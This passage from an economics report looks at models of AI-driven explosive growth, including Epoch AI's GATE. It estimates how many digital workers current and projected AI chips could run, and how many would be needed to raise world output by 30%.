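| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.19 | 1.78 | 17% |
| 0.45 | Low end of the range from Knoblach and colleagues | 1.39 | 2.09 | 13% |
| 0.6 | Epoch AI's GATE model (below) | 1.84 | 2.76 | 10% |
| 0.87 | High end of the range from Knoblach and colleagues | 15 | 23 | 3% |

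(Own calculations from the two formulas. The last column is 1 − 1.3^(−(1−σ)).)

σ would matter a great deal if automation stopped at a third of all work, but it matters much less if AI keeps taking over new tasks. In that case, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the required pace of automation from 17% to 10% a year, but both rates are many times the historical 1.7%. The main disagreement is therefore about how fast automation can go, which neither formula determines.

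### From chips to output in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the pace of automation as a result of spending on AI, and that spending as a result of what automation would be worth. Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, chips, research into better chips, research into better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner knows how the model works and chooses whatever makes people best off over time, counting future benefits somewhat less than present ones.

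The calculation then runs through four steps:

1. **Investment buys chips.** At the start, a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP a year. Expanding quickly costs disproportionately more, because new chip factories take about two years to build, and 30% of the stock wears out every year.
2. **Chips and software together give effective compute.** This is the number of operations the chips perform, multiplied by how much more each one achieves thanks to better software. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better chip designs help only the new ones.
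3. **Effective compute automates tasks.** Part of it trains larger models, which can do more kinds of work. The rest runs them as digital workers. One digital worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest.
4. **People and digital workers produce output.** The model adds them together within each task, combines the tasks with a σ of about 0.6, and combines the result with ordinary capital. Part of the output pays for the next round of investment.

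The link between training and automation is the most speculative part of the model. *GATE* starts with 10% of tasks automated and assumes that AI could do all of them after a training run of about 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The largest run at the start is 5 × 10^25, so the final one would be about 60 billion times as large. The automated share rises only over the last six factors of ten, each of which adds about 15% of all tasks (own arithmetic: 90% ÷ 6). The figure for full automation comes partly from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and *GATE* allows it to vary from 10^33 to 10^41.

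The σ of 0.6 comes from the range that Knoblach and colleagues report, so the warehouse problem applies to it too. The default settings also have people moving to the remaining tasks instantly and without cost.

### How quickly growth accelerates in the simulations

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, written for Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it reaches 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70%. They had not expected such large effects so long before full automation. Growth usually still accelerates when σ is considerably lower.

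Under the level-effect formula, a small increase in automation can raise output a lot. When the automated share of tasks rises from 10% to 30%, the work done by people and AI together rises by 89%, which raises output by 51% before any new buildings or ordinary machines are added. If workers can't move to the tasks that AI can't yet do, output rises by 29%. Spread over two years, that is growth of 23% a year if workers can move and 13% if they can't. These figures are this report's own calculations, and they assume σ is 0.606, the exponent on labour is 0.65 and digital workers are unlimited.

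Potlogea and Ho then made the simulation more cautious in three ways. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. Investors see a 50% chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks. Workers who lose their tasks to AI never find others. With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still passes 30% a year at around full automation.

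These changes test some of the main objections, and the third is harsher than anything likely to happen. But they don't test whether full automation is possible. The investors fear that AI might stop at 30%, but in the simulation it always goes on to master every task. *GATE* has no case like Jones and Tonetti's, in which 3% of tasks need people forever. It also ranks all tasks in a single order of difficulty, doesn't treat physical work separately, and leaves out regulation and the time businesses need to adopt new technology.

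Some omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, AI does not speed up research outside its own field, so productivity in the rest of the economy stays constant. The model also can't represent a case in which software improves itself very rapidly without a matching economic boom. Potlogea and Ho note that some critics call the model too aggressive and others call it far too conservative.

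### Investment of $25 trillion in a year

The model's forecasts for the near future are badly wrong. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of GWP. That is 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and 125 times the $200 billion that *GATE* uses as its starting figure for actual annual spending on AI computing. The model also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

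Potlogea and Ho are less ready to dismiss the investment figure. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth so much that enormous spending to get it sooner might pay off. Real investors may hold back because they would receive only a small part of the benefit, or because they expect regulation and heavy taxes. Adding the first two cautious assumptions, about research and investors' fears, still leaves the figure at around 15% of GWP, or some $16 trillion (own arithmetic from a GWP of $105 trillion). Potlogea and Ho admit that they don't know what causes the gap between the model's figure and actual investment, and that investors may see something the model gets wrong. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

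Investment drives everything else in the model, and the model overestimates it about a hundredfold. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that this error undermines the growth figures as well as the dates. Growth above 20% at 30% automation depends both on how strongly tasks depend on one another and on how quickly AI gets from 10% to 30%. If that took ten years instead of two, the same automation would add only 4% to 7% a year, depending on how far ordinary capital kept up (own arithmetic: 1.51^(1/10) = 1.04; 1.89^(1/10) = 1.07).

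## How many digital workers today's chips could run

The number of digital workers an economy can run depends on how many chips it has and how much computing one person's work takes. Analysts can estimate the number of chips fairly well but disagree widely about the computing needed per worker. Their published estimates range from 100,000 workers on OpenAI's chips in 2025 to the equivalent of 8 billion on all the AI chips that manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027. The extra chips explain only part of that gap, because two methods give answers 800 times apart even for the same OpenAI chips.

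None of these figures is a forecast of job losses, because seven million digital workers who can debug software can't drive seven million lorries.

### From chips to tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run with GPT-5. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI's chips produce in a day, then divided that by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day.

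OpenAI's daily inference compute can be estimated from its chips. The company had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI assigned 44% of them, or about 480,000, to inference. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that companies often use to run models, so 480,000 at top speed would perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day (own arithmetic). In practice, chips that serve a language model reach about 5% to 30% of their top speed. Epoch AI estimated roughly 10^25 FLOP a day.

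A language model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each of its active parameters, the learned numbers it uses to produce that token. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough to produce 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other route starts from customers. ChatGPT sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which suggests about 4 billion a day by September. Epoch AI assumed 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models:

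4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two routes gives a median of about 19 trillion. The routes roughly agree, which is encouraging because one starts from hardware and the other from use. Epoch AI also compared the result with Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) points out, Google's totals very likely include input text as well as the text its models generate.

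### A day's work in tokens

People think at about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day that comes to 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would equal the thinking of about 80 million people.

The thinking-speed method treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI tested this assumption using METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a human programmer an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, 3 to 33 times as many as the thinking-speed method assumes. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

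Epoch AI combined both methods into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from software tasks and far below the 80 million from thinking speed. That seems right, because the software figures come from actual tasks, while the thinking-speed figure is based only on how fast people and machines produce words.

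But software is only one kind of work, and the number of tokens AI needs to do an hour of human work varies by task. GPT-5 translates a document with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. AI is much slower at work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop programs. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) cites tests in which AI agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to finish the same computer task.

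The same post estimates that all the world's chips could run only 6.8 million digital employees, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone. It then argues that these employees could produce as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people. So the same chips might do the work of 7 million people who fill in forms on a screen, or of several hundred million who write reports.

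An estimate that counts every token as useful work is also likely to be too high. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 1 million written tokens per employee per day. By the software-task measure, that output equals the work of between 11,000 and 106,000 digital workers (own arithmetic: 85,000 × 1 million ÷ 8 million, or ÷ 0.8 million), but some of those tokens presumably went into abandoned drafts and code that nobody used.

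OpenAI has since added chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If the share used for inference and the number of workers per chip stayed the same, the median estimate would rise from 7 million to about 11 million digital workers (own arithmetic: 7 × 1.7 ÷ 1.1 = 10.8). Google DeepMind may have had almost as many chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* gives a wide range of about 1 million to 2.5 million.

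### Comparing chips with brains

The older method divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, without counting tokens. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, that is enough to match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but dividing its published figures gives a ratio of 60 to 70 (7 million ÷ 116,000 ≈ 60; 7 million ÷ 100,000 = 70).

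The two estimates in that ratio also treat working hours differently. The 116,000 brains run around the clock, while the token method compares a full day of machine time with an eight-hour human workday. If each brain could cover three eight-hour shifts, the chips would supply about 350,000 digital workers, and the token estimate would be only 20 times as high.

The remaining factor of 20 comes from two large differences that partly cancel. At the speed of human thought, about 8.4 tokens a second, GPT-5 performs about 4.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, which is 225 times less than the brain is supposed to perform. But the median of 7 million implies that the model needs about 11 times as many tokens as a person to get the same work done, and 225 ÷ 11 is about 20. (Own arithmetic, using 10^25 FLOP ÷ 19 trillion tokens = 5.3 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and 80 million ÷ 7 million = 11.)

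The brain method is also sensitive to how busy the chips are. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that one H100 could do the work of 1.6 brains, so 480,000 H100s would match 770,000 brains, more than six times the number above. With their higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 FLOP per second, the same chips would match only 77,000 brains (own arithmetic).

There is little reason to use this method for existing models, because analysts can estimate how much computing they use without guessing how much the brain does. The method makes more sense for a full substitute for a human worker, because nobody has built one and so its token use can't be measured. Such a system might need far less computing than a brain, but it might also need far more than GPT-5, in which case estimates based on today's token counts would greatly overstate how many copies the chips could run.

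Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would each use about 5 × 10^20 FLOP a year (own arithmetic), compared with about 3 × 10^22 for a brain running continuously. Both figures fall within *GATE*'s range of 10^15 to 10^24, which is wide enough to include almost any estimate.

### Why memory limits the work of each chip

Chips serving a language model run far below their top speed, mainly because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor. They must also fetch the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the tokens already processed in that conversation.

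Epoch AI works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each fetch produces one token for every user the rack is serving, so serving 500 users at once produces 500 tokens per fetch instead of one.

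The chips must still read each user's notes separately. The notes for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens fill roughly 280 megabytes, so 500 users add 0.24 milliseconds. Fetching the data for one round of tokens then takes 1.1 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a quarter as long (own calculation from Epoch AI's figures), so faster processors would hardly help at this stage.

Agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, need much more memory per user. A coding agent that keeps 128,000 tokens of files and earlier steps in view needs about 4.2 gigabytes for its notes. The rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory can hold about 3,000 such agents, or 43 per chip, however fast its processors are (own arithmetic: (13.4 − 0.5) ÷ 0.0042 = 3,070).

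Engineers can use the hardware more efficiently. While the memory is busy with one user's reply, the idle processors can start processing the next user's text, since processing a long input requires mostly arithmetic. A small model can also draft several tokens ahead for the large model to check in one pass, which raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Epoch AI includes both methods in its estimate, then adjusts the result to fit 111 test runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their top arithmetic speed and 30% of their top memory speed. The adjustment reduces the estimate from more than 600,000 tokens a second per rack to about 400,000.

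### What the newest chips could write in a day

To estimate capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips run Kimi K2.6, with each user receiving at least 35 tokens a second. There were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. Their share of memory speed is similar. Together they can read about 28 million terabytes a second (own arithmetic: 48,000 racks × 576 terabytes a second = 27.6 million), and Epoch AI estimates 68 to 75 million for all AI chips shipped.

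The number of digital workers today's chips could run depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it writes. The table also converts the results into digital workers, using GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a day of software work. That rate is reasonable for Kimi K2.6 because the two models score similarly on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Typical use | Tokens written per second | Digital workers (own arithmetic) |
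|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion | 220 million to 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 | Average coding agent | 6 billion | 65 to 650 million |
| 128,000 | Agent on a long task | 500 million | 5 to 54 million |

The move from short questions to long tasks cuts capacity 40-fold. But the bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads all 128,000 tokens from the beginning. An agent that takes a hundred steps mostly sends the same text each time, and the chips can store the results of processing that text and reuse them at the next step. Companies already charge less for text stored this way.

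These figures leave out the other 60% of the world's AI computing speed, but multiplying them by 2.5 would overstate the total because older chips are much worse at running agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark in which one GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once, while an H200, which is an H100 with more memory, ran 1.4. This 41-fold difference is far larger than the difference in their arithmetic speeds.

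H100 equivalents are a poor guide to how many agents a set of chips can run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026) compares chips by their memory and the connections between chips, as well as by their FLOP per second. The choice of measure also affects estimates of how fast capacity is growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

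### The agents that memory could support by 2027

Memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. The four largest designers of AI chips bought more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. They could get more logic chips by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but they already buy nearly all the HBM, so they have to wait for new memory factories to get more.

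Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use this bottleneck to estimate how many agents could run on chips shipped from 2025 through 2027. They calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips the projected HBM shipments for those years could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

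Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents running at once for the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the chips could run about 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, but 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese one. The choice of model therefore affects the estimate more than any plausible error in the forecast of memory shipments.

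If each chip ran 57.5 agents, as in the GB300 benchmark, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips, about ten times the number of GB200s and GB300s that existed at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic).

The estimate is also an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip runs agents. Some chips will train models or run experiments, and others will sit in warehouses until data centres are ready for them. To calculate the agents' potential revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing serves paying customers. On that assumption, the range for frontier models would fall to between 7 and 34 million agents (own arithmetic).

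### From agents to full-time workers

An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye count each agent as 4.2 workers (168 ÷ 40). At that rate, 33 to 171 million agents are equivalent to about 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and 1.9 billion agents to about 8 billion workers.

This conversion assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, although Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster and that the quality of their work varies. It also assumes that agents always have useful work to do, including at night and on weekends. Real agents spend some of their time waiting for a program to finish or for somebody to answer a question. Benchmarks can exclude such pauses. For example, the test described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* uses only periods when every agent has been active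 for at least 30 seconds.

Tokens offer a way to check the factor of 4.2. At 35 tokens a second, an agent that never stops writes about 21 million tokens a week. GPT-5 would need 4 to 40 million tokens for a programmer's 40-hour week, so one such agent would do the work of somewhere between 0.5 and 5.3 people. A factor of 4.2 is thus possible but near the top of the range. With the wider range, the 33 to 171 million agents would match between 17 and 900 million workers. (Own arithmetic. A newer model might write faster or need fewer tokens, which would raise these numbers.)

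Speed matters just as much in forecasts that count copies of a model. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier estimate that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. Measured by thinking speed, those copies would equal about 1.4 million people working eight-hour days. This is our own calculation, which assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute and that the copies run around the clock (600 ÷ 380 × 3 = 4.7 people per copy).

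AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about 1 million AI copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If speed translated directly into work, those copies would do as much as 210 million full-time employees (own arithmetic, 1 million × 50 × 4.2, where 4.2 is the ratio of a 168-hour week to a 40-hour one). The real number would be lower for jobs with many delays that faster thinking can't shorten, such as waiting for a laboratory test or a delivery.

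### Which estimate to use

The table converts agents into workers and marks the results that are this report's own calculations.

| Method | Date of estimate | Chips covered | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at human thinking speed | October 2025 | OpenAI's inference compute, 480,000 H100 equivalents | 80 million |
| Tokens, from software tasks | October 2025 | Same | 2.4 to 24 million |
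| Both token methods combined | October 2025 | Same | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Brain speed, around the clock | October 2025 | Same | 100,000 |
| Brain speed, three eight-hour shifts | Own calculation | Same | 350,000 |
| 01.me's count of digital employees | March 2026 | The whole world's | 6.8 million |
| World token capacity, with agents' longer inputs | May 2026, own conversion | All GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 | 5 to 650 million |
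| Memory, frontier models | October 2026 | All AI chips from memory shipped in 2025–2027 | 140 to 720 million |
| Memory, DeepSeek V4 Pro | October 2026 | Same | 8 billion |

The software-task method is the best choice for estimating how much work one AI company could take on now, because it starts from real tasks and chips the company already has. An estimate for a different occupation would need tasks from that occupation in place of METR's, since the number of tokens per hour of human work could easily be ten times higher or lower.

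The world token estimate suits questions about existing chips and a known model. For the next year or two, the memory estimate is more useful, but only after subtracting the chips that will be training models, running experiments or waiting for a data centre. The figure of 8 billion workers assumes that the agents run DeepSeek V4 Pro and that it is good enough for the job, so it would be misleading to assume those workers would have the abilities of Claude Fable 5.

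Choosing a number of digital workers is harder for growth models that assume AI can fully substitute for human workers. Estimates based on software tasks reflect how much computing today's AI uses for work it can already do, but a system that could also run a hospital ward may need a very different amount. Estimates based on the human brain at least refer to something that can do all human work. A cautious modeller would use both estimates for OpenAI's 2025 chips, 350,000 and 7 million workers, and check whether the conclusion holds despite the 20-fold difference.

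## How many digital workers a jump in world output would take

By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's chips could run 7 million digital workers in late 2025. Even if those workers could do every job, they would raise world output by only about 0.12%. Raising it by 30% in one year would take about 2 billion. If AI could do only a fifth of all tasks, it would take at least 2.6 billion, and even an unlimited number might not be enough.

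### If AI could do every task

These figures come from the simple production function, Y = A × L^a × K^(1−a), with digital workers included in L. Suppose that a is 0.6, that 3.6 billion people work, and that technology and other capital stay the same for the year. Other capital means everything except AI chips, such as factories, lorries and offices. Adding 7 million full substitutes raises labour by 0.2%, and output becomes

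(3.607 ÷ 3.6)^0.6 = 1.0012 times its old level (own arithmetic)

World output is about $105 trillion, so the gain would be worth some $120 billion a year. Epoch AI also concludes that 7 million digital workers would be too few to cause explosive growth, even as full substitutes for human workers, because the human workforce is about 500 times larger.

For a 30% rise in output, labour has to grow by a factor of

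1.3^(1/0.6) = 1.55 (own arithmetic)

The jump in output would require adding about 2 billion digital workers (55% of 3.6 billion). Labour must grow faster than output because the new workers share the existing factories and lorries.

The number of digital workers needed stays in the low billions under other reasonable assumptions. It is 1.6 billion if a is 0.7, and 3.1 billion if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and other capital is 0.3 (own arithmetic: 0.6 × L^−2.33 + 0.4 = 1.3^−2.33 gives L = 1.85 times today's labour).

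Timing matters more. GWP is a total for the whole year, so the 2 billion digital workers would have to be at work from 1 January. If companies started with none and added them steadily, they would need about 4 billion by the end of December (own arithmetic; if labour rises steadily to 2.125 times its old level, output averages 1.30 times its old level over the year).

If other capital also grows by 30%, 30% more labour is enough, which means 1.1 billion digital workers in the first year. But the world would also have to add almost a third to its existing stock of factories, lorries and offices. Repeating the increase year after year takes far more workers, as the table shows.

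| Years of 30% growth | Digital workers if other capital keeps pace | Digital workers if other capital stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 5 | 9.8 billion | 28 billion |
| 10 | 46 billion | 280 billion |

(Own calculations, 3.6 × (1.3^t − 1) and 3.6 × (1.3^(t/0.6) − 1) billion after t years, with technology and the human workforce constant.)

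Two billion digital workers would therefore produce only one year of explosive growth, unless their number kept rising.

### If AI could do only some tasks

Suppose now that AI can do a share f of all tasks, people can do all of them, and each task initially uses the same amount of labour. Companies put digital workers on the tasks AI can do, and the people who did those tasks move to other work.

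While some people are still doing tasks that AI could do, each additional digital worker frees one of them. The economy gains one worker, just as if the population had grown. It can spread its L people and D digital workers evenly over all tasks, so the tasks AI can do need f × (L + D) workers. Digital workers fill all of those places when

D = f × (L + D), which gives D = f × L ÷ (1−f)

If f is 0.2, the limit is 900 million digital workers (own arithmetic, 0.2 × 3.6 billion ÷ 0.8 = 0.9 billion). At that limit, 720 million people have moved to tasks that AI can't do, every task has 25% more labour, and output is 14% higher (1.25^0.6 = 1.14). The value of σ between tasks doesn't affect output up to this point, because labour has grown by the same proportion in every task.

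Past 900 million, there is nobody left to free. More digital workers only produce more of the tasks AI can do, and the economy's effective labour, N, becomes

N = [f × (D/f)^ρ + (1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

For a 30% rise in output, N has to reach 5.57 billion, which is 1.55 times today's workforce. That takes 2.6 billion digital workers at σ = 1, where the formula becomes (D/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f), and 25 billion at σ = 0.5. Of those 25 billion, the first 2.6 billion would raise output by 24%, and the other 22 billion would add less than 6 percentage points (own arithmetic).

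If AI can do only a fifth of tasks and σ is 0.5, digital workers can raise labour by at most 56% (1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56), however many there are, which caps the gain in output at 31%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the gain in output is capped at 21%, so a 30% rise is impossible.

All of this assumes that 720 million people can change tasks within a year. Many might do so without changing employers, like a clerk who stops typing up notes and spends more time with customers. If nobody could change tasks, 900 million digital workers would raise output by 7% instead of 14% at σ = 0.5, and no number of digital workers could raise it by more than 14% (own arithmetic: the digital workers would join the 720 million people on those tasks, making labour there 2.25 times its old level, so output would be (0.2/2.25 + 0.8)^−0.6 = 1.07 times its old level; the upper limit is 0.8^−0.6 = 1.14 times).

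### When more chips stop helping

The table repeats the calculation for other automated shares.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Digital workers when people have left all those tasks | Output gain at that point | Needed for a 30% gain, σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | 7% | 11 billion | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20% | 900 million | 14% | 2.6 billion | 25 billion | Impossible |
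| 30% | 1.5 billion | 24% | 2.0 billion | 2.1 billion | 2.2 billion |
| 40% | 2.4 billion | 36% | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion | 2.0 billion |

(Own calculations from the formulas above, with a = 0.6 and other capital fixed.)

Once AI can do about 35% of tasks, a 30% rise in output takes 2 billion digital workers regardless of σ, because people would still be doing some of the tasks AI could do and the only shortage would be of digital workers. Below that share, the number needed can rise steeply. At σ = 0.5, an economy where AI can do 20% of tasks needs twelve times as many digital workers as one where it can do 30%.

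The smallest share that makes a 30% rise possible is just under 20% at σ = 0.5 and 26% at σ = 0.3. The second figure is higher than the 17% in the earlier comparison of σ values because other machines could also move between tasks there. Here they stay fixed, and labour has to rise by 55%.

The same formula gives the share of tasks at which a given number of chips becomes the only limit. With D digital workers, that share is D ÷ (L + D).

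| Digital workers | Chips that could run them | Gain in output if AI can do enough tasks | Share of tasks AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | OpenAI's inference compute, October 2025 | 0.12% | 0.2% |
| 140 million | All AI chips shipped in 2025–2027, frontier models, low estimate | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 720 million | Same, high estimate | 12% | 17% |
| 2 billion | Those needed for a 30% gain | 30% | 35% |
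| 8 billion | All AI chips shipped in 2025–2027, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 102% | 69% |

(Own calculations. The numbers of workers in the second and third rows come from Stewart, and the number in the last row comes from Li and Bye. All three assume that every chip runs agents day and night.)

With only 7 million digital workers, chips are the constraint as soon as AI can do 0.2% of the world's work. In this model, teaching AI more tasks would then add nothing to output, because the existing chips would already be fully occupied with work of equal value. The disputed value of σ starts to affect how much digital workers could add only when companies can run hundreds of millions of them. In the last row, 8 billion digital workers could double world output, but only if they could do more than two thirds of all tasks, including a great deal of physical work.

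So output is limited first by the supply of chips and later by the share of tasks AI can automate. The point where the second limit takes over depends on how quickly each of them grows. If chips became plentiful while AI could still automate only 10% of tasks, the economy would reach the second limit at 400 million digital workers, with world output up 7%.

### The chips needed for 2 billion workers

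Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would run on 480,000 H100 equivalents, or about 15 workers per H100 equivalent. At that ratio, 2 billion workers would need about 135 million H100 equivalents for inference. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the same hardware is 400,000 to 300 million workers. At the low end, 2 billion workers would need 2.4 billion H100 equivalents, and at the high end, 3 million (own arithmetic, using the unrounded 1.975 billion workers).

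The whole compute stock would have to be larger, because companies also train models and run experiments. If 44% of it served customers, the share that Epoch AI assigned to OpenAI, the total would be about 310 million H100 equivalents. That is some 15 times the world's stock at the end of 2025, which was about 21 million. (Own arithmetic. Epoch AI counts 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up 40% of the world's AI computing speed. Treating each as 2.5 H100s, roughly its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic, gives 3.4 × 2.5 ÷ 0.4 = 21 million.)

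Newer chips can run more workers for the same arithmetic speed. The growth rates in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that each H100 equivalent can run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The same gain would raise the October 2025 ratio from 14.6 to about 26 workers per H100 equivalent (own arithmetic: 14.6 × 4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 25.8), and 2 billion workers would then need about 77 million H100 equivalents for inference.

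*Compute as People*, a blog post by caseymilkweed, instead uses prices to estimate how many knowledge workers AI chips could replace. In METR's software tests, about $80 of model use did work that would take a human 13 hours. That comes to about $6 per hour of work, half of what it cost to rent an H100 for an hour from Amazon's cloud service. At that rate, one H100 would do two hours of expert work every hour, and the 4 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2024 would do 8 million hours. The post compares those 8 million with 1 billion knowledge workers and concludes that the chips could replace about 1% of them.

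That comparison is too low by a factor of 4.2, because chips can run around the clock. The same chips would match about 34 million full-time workers, or 3% (own arithmetic: 8 million × 4.2), and each H100 would match 8.4 workers. But this ratio depends on two prices that have little to do with how much computing a chip does. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would pay for two hours of chip time, and the ratio would fall to 2.1. If half of the $6 were the AI company's profit, the ratio would double.

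| Basis for the ratio | Workers per H100 equivalent | H100 equivalents for 2 billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | 15 (0.8 to 625) | 135 million (3 million to 2.4 billion) |
| The same, with newer chips | 26 | 77 million |
| caseymilkweed's prices | 8 | 235 million |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 1.7 to 8.7 | 230 million to 1.2 billion |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97 | 20 million |
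| Brain speed, three eight-hour shifts | 0.7 | 2.7 billion |

(Own calculations. The rows for Li and Bye divide the numbers of workers in the previous table by 33 million GB300s, the number implied by 1.9 billion agents at 57.5 per chip, and treat each as 2.5 H100s.)

Li and Bye's ratios are newer than Epoch AI's original one, but they count only hours, not the work done in them. The figure of 97 also depends on how fast each agent has to write. The Artificial Analysis benchmark behind it measures how many agents a system can run while meeting targets for speed and response time, and NVIDIA reports results at 20 and 60 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second, an agent running nonstop writes 12 million tokens a week. GPT-5 needed 4 to 40 million tokens for a programmer's week of work, so such an agent might match 0.3 to 3 workers, instead of 4.2. If the 57.5 agents per chip ran at that speed,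 matching 2 billion workers would take 28 to 280 million H100 equivalents (own arithmetic, assuming DeepSeek V4 Pro needs as many tokens as GPT-5).

Both 77 million and 135 million fall within that range, so they are reasonable central figures for the kinds of work AI can do now. They are much less reliable for an AI that could fully substitute for a human worker. If running one took as much computing as a human brain is thought to use, the requirement would be about 2.7 billion chips, or about 130 times the end-2025 stock of 21 million (own arithmetic), before counting any chips for training.

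The supply of chips could also run out long after extra chips had stopped adding much to output. If AI can do a fifth of tasks and σ is 0.5, a 30% rise in output would take 25 billion digital workers, which would need 1.7 billion H100 equivalents at 15 workers each. The first 900 million workers would produce nearly half of that rise and need only 62 million H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the total.

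### What a digital worker is worth

Counting workers treats all labour as equally valuable, though wages vary widely. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, an average of $14,000 each. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's time at $50 to $100 an hour, or $100,000 to $200,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If wages measure what work is worth, one digital engineer adds as much as 7 to 14 average workers. A 30% rise in output would then take only 140 to 270 million digital engineers. At the October 2025 ratio, they would run on 9 to 19 million H100 equivalents, fewer than the world had at the end of that year (own arithmetic: 0.55 × $50 trillion ÷ $200,000 or $100,000).

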